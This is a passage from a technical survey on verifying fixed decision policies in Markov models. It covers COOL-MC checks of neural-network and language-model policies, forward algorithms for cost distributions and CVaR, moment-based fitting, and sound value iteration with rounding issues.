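| Freeway: a chicken crosses the road safely | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Freeway: it turns back to its starting position | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: a falling object hits the climber | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: the agent hits an obstacle within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

In Crazy Climber, the deterministic estimate of the collision probability is 0, because the policy's most probable actions never lead to a collision. The actual policy's collision probability is 1, because the property has no time limit and the small chance of a bad move keeps recurring.

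Deterministic estimates can also be too pessimistic. When the docking robot retries with probability 0.8 at *stuck*, *retry* is its most probable action there, so the estimate is for policy A. Policy A fails the requirement with 0.0125, but the robot's actual policy passes with 0.0096.

The monolithic results are correct, but they are bounds over all policies. The docking robot's bounds, 0 and 0.025, lie on either side of the permitted 0.01, so they can't be used to determine whether a particular policy meets the requirement.

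Gross and Spieker expect monolithic checking to run out of memory sooner than their own method, but their measurements support this only weakly. In all four tests, the randomised policy could reach every state, so its chain had as many states as the full MDP, though 28 to 42 percent fewer transitions. Crazy Climber's chain of 40,960 states took 1,313 seconds, almost all of it to build, while building and checking the full MDP took 0.4 seconds. The deterministic estimate needed 8,192 states and 146 seconds. Building only the reachable states therefore saves a lot when the network always picks the same action in a state, but can save almost nothing when it randomises.

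### Sepsis treatment

Gross (2026) applied the method to a medical benchmark in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*. The MDP comes from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Choudhary et al. (2024), who published the benchmark, sorted the patients' conditions into clusters, made each cluster a state, and estimated the transition probabilities from the recorded treatments. The MDP has 717 states and 25 actions. Each action combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluids with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

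This MDP is small enough for Storm to solve completely. The highest survival probability for any policy is 0.8751 and the lowest is 0.633. Gross trained a network to copy the optimal policy and then refined it by reinforcement learning, with a safeguard that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The network's induced chain had the optimal survival probability of 0.8751. This is a useful check that the construction works, but it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because the training relied on the exact solution, which would not be available for a larger model.

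The chain still contained all 717 states, but the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045. Gross used it to answer questions that can't be answered from a survival rate. For example, about 22 percent of patients survive without receiving either treatment, and 54 percent at some point receive the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors.

Gross also removed the network's 47 inputs one at a time, rebuilt the chain and recomputed the survival probability. Removing the fluid dose from the previous four hours lowered the probability most, so the network seems to base the next dose mainly on the last one and much less on the patient's condition. This works perfectly in the model because dose and condition are closely related there. Gross warns that it could fail where that relationship is different, and that nobody should draw medical conclusions from the benchmark.

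### Bridge maintenance

As a second application, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) extends a published model of a single bridge to an MDP of three bridges that share a maintenance budget. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) down to 0 (failed). Gross took the deterioration probabilities for the middle of this scale from the published model and made up the others, so the results don't describe real bridges. Every year for 20 years, the policy chooses between doing nothing, minor repairs, major repairs and replacement for each bridge. The budget refills every four years.

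The reduction was much larger here than for sepsis. The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions, while the chain for the trained network has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Building and checking the chain took 51 seconds. For the property that any bridge ever falls into poor condition, the chain needed only 5,174 states.

The probability that a bridge fails within the 20 years was 0.0355. This network therefore meets the paper's example requirement, a failure probability of at most 0.05, but the best possible policy has a failure probability of 0. The probability was 0.119 that some bridge becomes critical and 0.362 that some bridge becomes poor, and each of these is also 0 under the best policy for it.

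Gross then changed the network's input so that the year was always one of the last four, and rebuilt the chain. The failure probability more than doubled, to 0.075. The network had learned to do less maintenance near the end of the 20 years, because failures after year 20 don't affect its reward. The average reward would not have revealed this, because doing less maintenance late is a good strategy for maximizing it.

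The network can also select a combination of repairs that the remaining budget does not cover. The simulator then substitutes the first affordable combination on a fixed list. This fallback is part of the policy that COOL-MC checks, so deploying the same network with a different fallback would induce a different chain.

### Language models as policies

A large language model can also serve as a policy if something translates between states and text. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, combine three parts. An encoder I turns the state s into a prompt, the model f answers it, and a parser O extracts an action from the answer:

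π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

If the parser finds no valid action, it uses a default action. COOL-MC then builds the chain as it would for any other network, using one prompt per reachable state.

The three MDPs were hand-written benchmarks that came with COOL-MC: a taxi that must not run out of fuel, a simple stock market, and Frozen Lake. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 by 4 grid of ice with four holes to reach a frisbee in the far corner. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides sideways. The researchers tested five small open models that ran on an ordinary computer, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

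With four of the five models, the agent fell into the water with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy from reinforcement learning. With the fifth, Mistral 7B, the probability was 0, but its chain had only 4 states and 10 transitions, too few to reach the frisbee, which is six moves from the start. The counts are consistent with a model that answers "up" everywhere in the top row, so that the agent pushes against the edge of the grid and slides back and forth forever. A requirement that the agent reach the frisbee would have caught this. A cost requirement catches it automatically, because a run that never reaches its goal has infinite cost by definition.

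In the taxi task, three of the five models ran out of fuel with certainty. The prompt included the taxi's position and fuel level but nothing about the passengers, and the only instruction was to avoid running out of fuel. The two models with a fuel risk of 0 therefore solved an easier problem than transporting passengers without running out of fuel. One of them also gave two invalid answers in a chain of only six states, so its success was partly due to the parser's default.

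Language models normally choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different actions. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds to make the outputs repeatable. The resulting chain is exact for the model with those seeds, but not for a model that samples anew each time. Suppose a language model controls the docking robot, takes *short*, and outputs "retry" for the *stuck* prompt 80 percent of the time and "tow" otherwise. With a fixed seed, COOL-MC would record the same output for every visit to *stuck*. It would therefore build either the chain for policy A, with a probability of 0.0125 of exceeding 36, or the chain for policy C, with a probability of 0. The correct probability is again 0.0096.

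The tool could use the averaging formula instead if it had the probabilities of the answers, but Ollama, the software that ran the models, did not provide them at the time. Even with these probabilities, the calculation is easy only for one-word answers. A model that reasons at length before it answers can reach the same action through an enormous number of different texts, and the probability of the action is the sum of the probabilities of all those texts.

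### Hidden memory

COOL-MC supports only memoryless policies, and it queries a policy only once per state, so it cannot detect whether the policy has memory. Suppose the docking robot's controller contains policy B's counter but the model doesn't. The tool would query the controller once at *stuck*, get *retry*, and apply that action to every later visit. It would therefore build the chain for policy A and wrongly report that B fails a requirement.

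The error can also lead the tool to understate a risk. A controller that retries twice before it calls a tow exceeds 36 with probability 0.025, but the tool would again build policy A's chain and report half that, 0.0125. A language model that keeps its earlier conversation in the prompt has this kind of hidden memory, and so does a network that carries internal values from one step to the next.

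In the sepsis paper, Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state, which amounts to using the pairs (s, m) of policy B. This works well for a counter but is much harder for a long conversation, or for internal values that differ at almost every step, because the chain then needs a new state for nearly every history.

If the analyst cannot access the policy's memory, they can still calculate bounds by keeping every action that the policy might choose in each state. This gives a smaller MDP instead of a chain, and a model checker can find its best and worst cases. For a robot that takes *short* and might choose any action at *stuck*, these are again 0 and 0.025, which are too far apart to show whether the policy meets the requirement.

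### Observations that merge states

A policy often receives less information than the model contains, as in the taxi prompt. The induced chain is still correct as long as it keeps the full states. COOL-MC translates a state into an observation only to query the policy. Two states with the same observation get the same action, but each keeps its own transitions. In the bridge study, Gross reduced the condition of the first bridge from ten values to three before passing it to the network. The failure probability changed only from 0.03547 to 0.03542, and both values are exact for the model.

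The chain is wrong if its states are the observations. Several system states can share an observation, and what happens next may depend on which of them the system is in. A chain built on observations cannot represent that dependence. This is the same mistake as leaving out B's counter, and it too can change the tail while preserving the average.

The MDP may already contain this mistake before any policy comes in. The sepsis model treats all patients in a cluster as identical. If some of them are recovering and others are deteriorating, their futures differ in a way that the model cannot represent, and neither COOL-MC nor Storm can detect it. The bridge model assumes that inspectors' ratings are the true conditions, although Gross cites research in which inspectors' ratings of the same component differed by several points. (Noisy observations are the subject of a later section.)

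### Too many states

Even the reachable part of a model can be too large. In the bridge model, each additional bridge multiplies the number of possible combinations of conditions by ten. If a policy visits only a small share of these combinations, the model can include more bridges, but the reachable part still eventually becomes too large.

With language models, the time per query becomes the limit long before memory does. DeepSeek-R1 is the smallest of the five models, but it reasons before it answers, and it took 15,276 seconds to produce a Frozen Lake chain of 17 states, about 15 minutes per state. It hit the five-hour time limit in the stock market environment, where Llama 3.2 finished a chain of 691 states in 11 minutes.

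Keeping several actions per state can help with hidden memory, and it can also keep the model small. In the taxi experiment with longer shifts, Gross and colleagues kept every action that at least one of their five networks would choose. The resulting MDP had 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 in the full model. It still contained a policy that completed all ten jobs with certainty, which none of the five networks could do alone.

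## Computing the full cost distribution of a fixed policy

Policy A's cost distribution is easy to write down by hand because its runs all follow the same pattern. In a chain with millions of states, runs branch and rejoin in so many ways that a tool needs a systematic method of adding up their probabilities. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues use a forward algorithm, which follows all possible runs at once, one step at a time.

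### The forward algorithm

The algorithm takes the induced chain, a cost r(s) for each step out of a state s, a set of goal states and a tolerance ε. The costs must be whole numbers, but fractional costs can be converted to whole numbers by changing the units.

The algorithm first searches the chain's graph for traps, which are groups of states that contain no goal and that a run can never leave. (The technical name is a bottom strongly connected component without a goal state.) A run that enters a trap has infinite cost by definition, so the algorithm doesn't need to follow it further. None of the robot's four policies has a trap. If the robot could lose a wheel and never be repaired, *wheel lost* would be a trap.

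The algorithm then keeps a list of pairs (s, c), each with the probability that a run is now in state s and has cost c so far. The list starts with the single pair (*start*, 0), which has probability 1. In each pass, every pair that is not yet at a goal hands its probability m on to its successors:

(s, c) gives m · P(s, s′) to (s′, c + r(s))

If several pairs contribute to the same new pair, the algorithm adds their contributions. Pairs at a goal keep their probability, and any probability that enters a trap is assigned to the cost ∞. The algorithm stops once the unresolved probability u, the total probability of runs that have reached neither a goal nor a trap, is at most ε.

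Runs that have reached the same state with the same cost so far have the same probabilities for what happens next, so the algorithm can merge them into one state-cost pair. For example, a robot on a grid that has moved ten cells right and ten cells up may have taken any of 184,756 routes. If each move costs 1, all of these routes lead to the same pair.

For policy A and ε = 0.001, the passes look like this:

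| After | Cost so far | Docked at this cost | Still stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *short* | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| retry 1 | 14 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| retry 2 | 24 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| retry 3 | 34 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| retry 4 | 44 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| retry 5 | 54 | 0.00313 | 0.00313 |
| retry 6 | 64 | 0.00156 | 0.00156 |
| retry 7 | 74 | 0.00078 | 0.00078 |

After the seventh retry, u is 0.00078 and the algorithm stops.

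Without the search for traps, the algorithm might never stop, because the probability inside a trap would never be resolved. The search also makes the result more informative than an expected cost. If the robot lost its wheel in one run out of a thousand, its expected cost would be infinite, whatever the other 999 runs cost. The distribution would assign probability 0.001 to an infinite cost and the rest to finite costs, so an analyst could still compare the probability of exceeding 36 with the designers' limit.

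Anyone who implements the algorithm from the pseudocode should calculate u directly. The paper's text describes the stopping rule correctly, but the pseudocode subtracts all the probability that has ever entered a trap from a total that includes only the latest arrivals. Suppose *short* docks the robot with probability 0.9, gets it stuck with probability 0.05 and makes it lose a wheel with probability 0.05. After one retry, 0.025 of the probability is unresolved, but the pseudocode computes 0.025 − 0.05, gets a negative number and stops.

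### What the tolerance guarantees

When the algorithm stops, each run has reached a goal, entered a trap or remained unresolved. Take any set C of finite costs, and let R(C) be the probability of the runs that have already reached a goal with a cost in C. The unresolved runs may all end up in C, or none of them may, so

R(C) ≤ P(X ∈ C) ≤ R(C) + u

and u is at most ε.

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues print a different bound for a single cost i:

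μ(i) ≤ μ̂(i) ≤ μ(i) + ε

Here μ is the true distribution and μ̂ is the algorithm's output. Only the right half is correct. Policy A costs 84 with probability 0.00039, but the output for 84 is 0 because the algorithm stopped at 74. The algorithm also counts unresolved runs as finished at their current cost, which gives 74 a probability of 0.00156, twice the true value. The correct statement is that μ̂(i) can be above or below μ(i) by at most ε.

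For safety requirements, the direction of the error matters. The output may record too low a cost for an unresolved run but never too high a cost, because costs are nonnegative. Writing X̂ for a cost drawn from the output, we get

P(X̂ > b) ≤ P(X > b) ≤ P(X̂ > b) + ε

so the output can make a policy look safer than it is. With ε = 0.02, the algorithm would stop on policy A after three retries, with 0.0125 unresolved at a cost of 34. The output would count these runs as finished and give a probability of 0 for exceeding 36. Someone who took this at face value would accept a policy that fails the requirement. Adding ε gives an upper bound of 0.02, which is above the permitted 0.01 and leaves the question open.

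After the fourth retry, all of policy A's unresolved runs have already cost 44, so they are certain to exceed 36. The runs that docked at exactly 44 also exceed 36, so the total probability of exceeding it is exactly 0.00625 + 0.00625 = 0.0125, and a smaller ε could not improve this answer. If every step has a positive cost, the algorithm can always get an exact answer for a given budget in this way.

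Similarly, the output gives a lower bound on the VaR, and counting only the finished runs gives an upper bound. For policy A at level 0.99, both bounds are 44. The upper bound exists only if at least a share α of all runs has finished at a finite cost, so ε must be smaller than 1 − α to be useful.

### Why the mean and the CVaR need more

A bound on the unresolved probability does not bound the mean or the CVaR, because unresolved runs can have arbitrarily high costs. For policy A with ε = 0.001, however, the output has a mean of 5.98 and a CVaR at level 0.99 of 54.9, slightly below the true values of 6.0 and 56.5.

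Now suppose that a robot whose first seven retries have all failed goes back to the factory, at a cost of 1,000,000. The forward algorithm stops before it reaches this outcome and returns the same distribution as before, with a mean of 5.98 and a CVaR of 54.9. All the probabilities in the output are still correct to within 0.001, but the true mean is now about 787 and the true CVaR about 78,180.

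A smaller ε would avoid the problem in this case. But for any ε, some model has a large enough cost with a small enough probability to cause it again, so ε alone does not bound the error in the mean.

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues measure another method's errors in means and CVaRs against forward results. This is probably harmless in their benchmarks. In two of them, every run ends within 15 steps, and in the others the time or cost of a single step is small compared with the total. But the accuracy of the reference depends on these properties of the benchmarks, and the tolerance does not guarantee it.

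### Adding the expected remaining cost

The usual equations for expected cost involve no truncation and give the expected remaining cost e(s) from every state. For policy A, e(*stuck*) is 20. To correct the mean, we add the unresolved runs' contribution of 0.00078 × 20 = 0.016 to the output's 5.984, which gives 6.0. In the version with the factory, e is 1,000,000 after the seventh failure, and the same correction gives 787.

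Meggendorfer uses the same idea for the CVaR of a chain that reaches its goal with probability 1. The definition of CVaR with v = VaR_α(X) can be rearranged to

CVaR_α(X) = v + E[ max(X − v, 0) ] / (1 − α)

Runs that cost exactly v have no excess over v, so the formula doesn't need to split the probability mass at v. If every step costs 1, the expected excess is the expected remaining cost after v steps, which equals the sum of p_v(s) · e(s) over all states s. Here p_v(s) is the probability of being in state s after v steps, and e(s) is the expected remaining cost from s.

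Policy A's steps cost 4 and 10, but the formula works without changes because every run that costs more than 44 passes through a cost of exactly 44. At that point the robot is stuck with probability 0.00625, and its expected remaining cost is 20. The expected excess is therefore 0.00625 × 20 = 0.125, and the CVaR at level 0.99 is

44 + 0.125 / 0.01 = 56.5

This matches the value calculated earlier from the definition. It is exact and needs only four retries, whereas the truncated distribution needed seven and still gave 54.9.

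In general, the cost of some runs jumps from below v to above it. The robot that retries with probability 0.8 and calls a tow with probability 0.2 has a VaR of 36 at level 0.99. With probability 0.0032, it calls a tow at a cost of 24 and finishes at 46, which is 10 over. With probability 0.0064, it is stuck at 34 with an expected remaining cost of 20.67, the first 2 of which only bring the total to 36. The expected excess is 0.0032 × 10 + 0.0064 × 18.67 ≈ 0.151, so the CVaR is about 36 + 0.151 / 0.01 = 51.1. Meggendorfer's general version computes the excess in the same way, adding each run's overshoot to its expected remaining cost.

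The paper also contains a small slip here. It defines VaR correctly, but the condition it gives for finding v in a chain selects a value one unit too low. With policy A's costs counted in single units, the condition would select 43, and the formula would return 56.75.

### Chains with enormous quantiles

Meggendorfer's method has to carry probability forward until it reaches the quantile, which can be exponentially large in the number of states. For example, suppose a robot has to get 20 coin flips right in a row to open a door. If it gets one wrong, it finishes the round anyway and starts again. The chain needs only about 40 states to record how many flips the robot has made and whether they were all right so far. But a round succeeds with probability 1 in 1,048,576, so the robot needs about 4.8 million rounds, or about 100 million steps, to open the door in 99 percent of runs. With 30 flips,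 it needs about 1,500 times as many steps.

Meggendorfer proves that it cannot get much worse than this. For a chain with |S| states and a smallest transition probability p_min, the VaR is at most of the order of

ln(1/(1 − α)) · |S| · (1/p_min)^|S|

and a chain like the one with the coin flips shows that the exponential growth is unavoidable. The level α matters much less, since going from 0.99 to 0.9999 only doubles the bound. The forward algorithm of Elsayed-Aly and colleagues is just as slow on such chains, because it has to continue until nearly all runs have finished.

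If every step costs 1, repeatedly squaring the transition matrix is a faster way to find the quantile. The first squaring gives the probabilities for two steps, the second for four, and so on. After 27 squarings, the matrix covers 134 million steps, and a binary search between the last two powers finds the quantile. The number of arithmetic operations is polynomial, but the exact probabilities can double in length with each squaring, so the running time is still exponential unless the tool rounds them. Squaring also tends to fill the matrix with nonzero entries. For a chain with 9.6 million states, the full matrix would have about 90 trillion entries, so this method is practical only for small chains.

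### Real-valued costs and moments

The forward algorithm is efficient when many runs reach the same state with the same total cost. If the cost is energy and the steps use 0.731 or 1.248 units, this rarely happens, and the list of pairs can keep growing. Converting to thousandths makes the costs whole numbers, but runs with different totals still have different totals.

In *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate a few moments of the total cost X (the expected values of X, X², X³ and so on). They fit a smooth distribution to these moments, so they don't need the list.

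The moments come from linear equations. If u_k(s) is the expected value of X^k from state s, then for every state that is not a goal

u_k(s) = Σ_i (k choose i) · r(s)^(k−i) · Σ_s′ P(s, s′) · u_i(s′), with i from 0 to k

where u₀ is 1 everywhere, and the other moments are 0 at a goal. (The formula printed in the paper stops at k − 1 and counts the term r(s)^k twice.) For policy A, the second moment at *stuck* satisfies

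u₂ = 10² + 2 × 10 × 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 · u₂

which gives u₂ = 600. At *start*, the second moment is 4² + 2 × 4 × 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 600 = 92. Subtracting the squared mean, 36, gives the variance of 56 that the earlier table listed for policy A.

Computing each moment of the cost requires solving one system of equations, which has one unknown per state and uses the lower moments. The method truncates nothing, so the moments are exact apart from rounding, however long the runs are.

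Ji and colleagues use Erlang distributions for the fit. An Erlang distribution describes the sum of *a* independent waiting times, each exponentially distributed with the same rate λ. Its mean is *a*/λ, and for a given mean it gets narrower as *a* grows. A weighted mixture of several Erlang distributions can have more than one peak. The method fixes the values of *a* in advance, usually at 3, 9 and 27, and an optimiser then looks for the weights and the common rate λ that bring the mixture's moments close to the true ones. The optimiser's objective also rewards high entropy, which favours spread-out distributions over ones with features that the moments do not require.

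The paper's running example is a drone with five flight phases, from takeoff to landing, and every transition uses some energy. The total energy used has a mean of 7.51 and a standard deviation of 4.91. Its distribution has two peaks, and few runs use an amount close to the mean.

Sometimes the moments settle a requirement without any fitting. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of being far above the mean for every distribution with variance σ²:

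P(X ≥ mean + d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + d²)

For the drone, Ji and colleagues apply a version with three moments and find that the energy stays within 15 with probability at least 0.68. This proves a requirement of 0.65 but not one of 0.8, which the drone also meets according to the fitted distribution.

Such inequalities are valid but very conservative, especially for small probabilities. For the docking robot's policy B, Cantelli's inequality shows that the probability that the cost exceeds 36 is at most 0.055, but the true probability is 0. Proving a limit of 0.01 with two moments requires a budget about ten standard deviations above the mean. For policy A, that budget is about 80, whereas the VaR at level 0.99 is 44.

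### How accurate the fitted distribution is

Ji and colleagues compared their fits with a million simulated runs of each model. They measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, across all budgets, between two distributions' probabilities of staying within the budget. For the models with whole-number costs, they did the same for histograms from Elsayed-Aly and colleagues' method.

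| Model | States | Erlang mixture | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 396 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Betting game | 891 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Deep-sea treasure | 1,756 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Herman's protocol | 2,048 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Leader election | 1,050 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Drone | 13 | 0.05 | – |
| Future investor | 2,899 | 0.17 | – |

The mixture was closer to the simulation in four of the five comparisons. The histogram was closer on leader election, where the cost is a whole number up to 10, so a histogram can represent its distribution exactly. The histograms are very unlikely to be output of the forward algorithm, which is accurate to within ε of the true distribution. They presumably come from the coarser approximation that Elsayed-Aly and colleagues use to search for policies.

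Distances between 0.05 and 0.17 are large compared with the probabilities in most safety requirements. A fit that may be off by 0.05 can't be used to determine whether the docking robot's cost exceeds 36 with probability 0.0125 or 0.01. The error in the tail may well be smaller than the largest error, but the measurements don't establish that. The reference simulation is far more accurate than the fits, with a standard error of at most 0.0005 for any probability.

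Using more moments and more components helped, though not reliably. For the future investor, a model of someone deciding when to invest in a fluctuating market, the distance was 0.17 with three moments and three components, rose to 0.26 with three moments and five components, and fell to 0.07 with four moments and six components. Ji and colleagues attribute such increases to numerical errors and to an optimiser that can get stuck in a poor solution. All experiments took less than five seconds on a laptop, but the largest model had only 2,899 states.

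A smooth distribution also fits atoms poorly. The total cost in Ji and colleagues' models has atoms, even though they write about continuous costs, because each step has a fixed cost, which need not be a whole number. For example, Policy A costs exactly 4 with probability 0.9. Its cumulative probability jumps from 0 to 0.9 at 4, so a continuous curve must be off by at least 0.45 on one side of the jump, however many moments it matches.

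The paper describes its approximation error as theoretically bounded, but its theorems give no bound for a particular mixture of three components fitted to three moments. They show that Erlang mixtures can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution, at every point where that distribution has no jump, as the number of components grows without limit. This result justifies the choice of Erlang distributions. The algorithm takes an "error bound" ε as an input, but uses it only to stop the optimiser once an iteration changes the objective by less than ε. In the forward algorithm, by contrast, ε limits the error in every probability.

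Matching moments alone cannot provide such a guarantee. A robot whose cost is 34 with probability 1/15 and 4 otherwise has the same mean (6) and variance (56) as policy A, but its cost never exceeds 36. The third moment would distinguish the two, though in general many distributions share any given finite set of moments. For a requirement with a limit of 0.01, the exact moments and the inequalities based on them can serve as proof, but the fitted curve is only an estimate.

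### Running times on large chains

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues compared the forward algorithm with distributional value iteration (described in a later section), which stores an approximate cost distribution for every state. They used three standard models from PRISM's benchmark suite. In the first, two parties sign a contract by exchanging secrets piece by piece. In the second, processors in a ring elect a leader by drawing random numbers. In the third, Herman's protocol, N processes in a ring pass tokens around at random until only one is left. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues have published the models and their code.

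| Model | States | Transitions | Highest cost covered | Forward | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signing | 9.6 million | 9.7 million | 50 | 1 s | 4,345 s |
| Leader election | 9.4 million | 10 million | 30 | 15 s | 577 s |
| Herman, N = 13 | 8,200 | 1.6 million | 100 | 14 s | 4 s |
| Herman, N = 15 | 33,000 | 14 million | 120 | 190 s | 57 s |
| Herman, N = 17 | 130,000 | 130 million | 140 | 2,369 s | 1,234 s |

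On the contract-signing model, the forward algorithm was more than 4,000 times as fast as value iteration. It computes a single distribution, for runs from the starting state, while value iteration computes one for each of the 9.6 million states. With costs from 0 to 50, value iteration repeatedly updates about 490 million probabilities. The forward algorithm does little work on this model because almost every state has just one successor, so most pairs pass all their probability to one other pair.

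In Herman's protocol with 17 processes, a state has about 1,000 successors on average, because every process with a token makes its own random choice. Each pass of the forward algorithm therefore takes a lot of computation. The algorithm also needs many passes, because the cost can be well over 100 before nearly all runs have finished. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues say value iteration was faster because of this wider range of costs.

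The two methods differed in accuracy, however. Value iteration stops when its distributions barely change between iterations, which does not guarantee that they are correct. For Herman's protocol with N = 17, its mean was off by 0.8 percent and its CVaR by 1.2 percent, the largest errors in the comparison. Part of value iteration's speed advantage may come from stopping earlier.

The number of states does not predict the running time well. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues also ran the forward algorithm on a policy for a robot that crosses a 150 by 150 grid with obstacles. This model has only 22,500 states, but the algorithm took 1,838 seconds. Obstacles delay the robot, so it can be in the same cell at many different costs. With costs up to 600, the algorithm may have to track as many as 13.5 million pairs of state and cost. If an analyst only has to check one budget, the algorithm can drop every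 pair whose cost is already over the budget and add its probability to the total probability of exceeding the budget.

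## Checking whether the solver's numbers are sound

The exact mean and CVaR depend on the expected remaining cost e(s), which a tool usually gets from a numerical solver. The solver's tolerance, unlike the forward algorithm's, often doesn't limit the error. If a solver returned 19 for e(*stuck*) instead of 20, policy A's computed CVaR at level 0.99 would be 55.9 instead of 56.5. The same solvers compute the probability of reaching a hazard, and an underestimate can make an unsafe system pass.

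### When value iteration stops

The usual method, value iteration, starts with a value of 0 for every state except the target and repeatedly recomputes each state's value from those of its successors. Variants are the default in PRISM and Storm, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024). For a robot that retries at *stuck*, the equation x = 10 + 0.5x produces the values 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, which approach 20 but never reach it. The tool therefore needs a stopping rule, and commonly stops once no value changes by more than a small threshold.

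This rule works well for the robot because the remaining error always equals the last change. At 18.75, the last change is 1.25 and the value is 1.25 short of 20.

Now take a machine that stays as it is with probability 0.9998 in each step, and otherwise either fails dangerously or shuts down safely, with probability 0.0001 each. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the hazard probability is 0.5. After n steps, value iteration has reached

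x_n = 0.5 × (1 − 0.9998^n)

and the next change is 0.0001 × 0.9998^n. With an absolute threshold of one in a million, the iteration stops after about 23,000 steps, near 0.495. The error is 0.005, about 5,000 times the threshold. If the designers allow a hazard probability of at most 0.497, the tool wrongly passes the machine.

For a single state that stays put with probability q, the remaining error is q/(1 − q) times the last change. That factor is 1 for the robot and 4,999 for the machine. A smaller threshold would rescue this model, but for any threshold there is a slower model that defeats it. (A solver could remove this particular loop by rearranging the equation to 0.0002x = 0.0001. Loops through many states cause the same slowness and are harder to remove.)

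Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, write that value iteration's stopping threshold has "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error. They explain that tools kept using it because value iteration converges fast enough on most case studies to keep the error below the threshold. Researchers first demonstrated errors above the threshold on artificial examples and later found them in benchmarks and real case studies.

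### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration runs a second value iteration that starts at 1 instead of 0 and approaches the true probability from above. For the machine, the upper value after n steps is 0.5 × (1 + 0.9998^n). When ordinary value iteration would have stopped, the lower value is 0.495 and the upper value is 0.505. The requirement's limit of 0.497 lies between them, so the tool has to continue. After about 25,600 steps the lower value passes 0.497, which proves that the machine violates the requirement.

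Getting the midpoint of the interval to within one in a million takes about 66,000 steps, each with twice the work, so it takes almost six times as much computation as the unreliable answer. If the limit were exactly 0.5, the interval could never be used to decide whether the requirement is met, because it would always contain values on both sides of the limit.

Expected costs are harder because, unlike probabilities, they have no general upper bound such as 1 to start from. Hartmanns and Kaminski describe the known way of calculating a starting bound as very conservative in practice, so the upper iteration starts far above the true value and takes many steps to come down.

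### End components

The two iterations may also fail to meet. An end component is a set of states in which some policy can keep the system forever. Suppose the docking robot has an extra action at *stuck*, *wait*, which costs nothing and leaves it stuck. The equation for the smallest expected cost becomes

x = min(10 + 0.5x, 22, x)

and every number from 0 to 20 solves it. Value iteration starts at 0, stays there and stops at once, since nothing has changed. It reports an expected cost of 4 from *start*. The correct value is still 6, because a robot that waits forever never docks and so has infinite cost. Even a threshold of zero would not catch this error. An iteration from above would come down to 20 at *stuck*, and the gap between 0 and 20 would never close.

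Hartmanns and Kaminski consider zero-cost loops rare in cost models, since they usually mean that the system can act endlessly without time passing. But steps have no cost in questions about maximum hazard probabilities, so any end component outside the target can leave the upper iteration stuck at 1. This happens because x = 1 satisfies x = max(x, …) if the policy can always choose to stay in the component.

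Merging each end component into a single state and keeping only the actions that leave it fixes the problem. For the robot, this deletes *wait*. Minimum hazard probabilities are simpler, because a policy that can stay in a hazard-free end component forever has a hazard probability of 0 there. Merging requires analyzing the graph and changing the model, which takes extra memory when memory is already scarce for large models.

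### Sound and optimistic value iteration

Quatmann and Katoen's *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) gets its upper bounds from the iteration itself. The method tracks the probability x of having reached the hazard within k steps and the probability y that the outcome is still open. If only one state is still open, its hazard probability p satisfies p = x + y·p, so p = x/(1 − y). For the machine, this gives 0.0001/0.0002 = 0.5 after a single step. With many open states, the smallest and largest of these ratios give a lower and an upper bound, which take longer to converge. The method needs no starting value for expected costs, but the tool still has to merge end components first.

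Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound and then tests it. The tool runs ordinary value iteration until it stops, adds a little to every value and performs one more step. If no value goes up in that step, the raised values are true upper bounds. If they all go up, the guess was too low, and the tool resumes ordinary value iteration from the values it had before raising them, with a smaller stopping threshold.

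In Hartmanns and Kaminski's example, the true probability is 0.5 and the first threshold is 0.05. Value iteration stops at 0.42. The guess of 0.47 rises to 0.476 in the next step, so the tool rejects it. With a threshold of 0.008, value iteration reaches 0.474, and the guess of 0.524 falls to 0.519, so 0.519 is a proven upper bound. Checking guesses this way adds little time on models where ordinary value iteration was already accurate. On slow models, the tool may need many guesses and can take longer than interval iteration.

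### Rounding and exact arithmetic

All of these methods assume exact arithmetic, but processors normally round each result to about 16 significant digits. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.7 comes out as 0.7999999999999999. A tool that added the probabilities of two branches this way would accept the requirement "below 0.8" when the true probability is exactly 0.8. Rounding can also push a computed lower bound above the true value.

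Hartmanns's *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes a tool that sets the rounding direction on modern processors, so that every operation for the lower bound rounds down and every operation for the upper bound rounds up. The bounds then stay valid, although the rounding may slow the iteration or keep the two bounds from meeting.

Exact fractions avoid rounding errors, but they can grow very long when a solver updates them repeatedly. After 23,000 steps, the machine's value is a fraction whose denominator has about 85,000 digits. Exact solvers therefore tend to use policy iteration, which fixes a policy, solves its equations directly, improves the policy and repeats until the policy stops changing. Solving the machine's equations directly gives 1/2.

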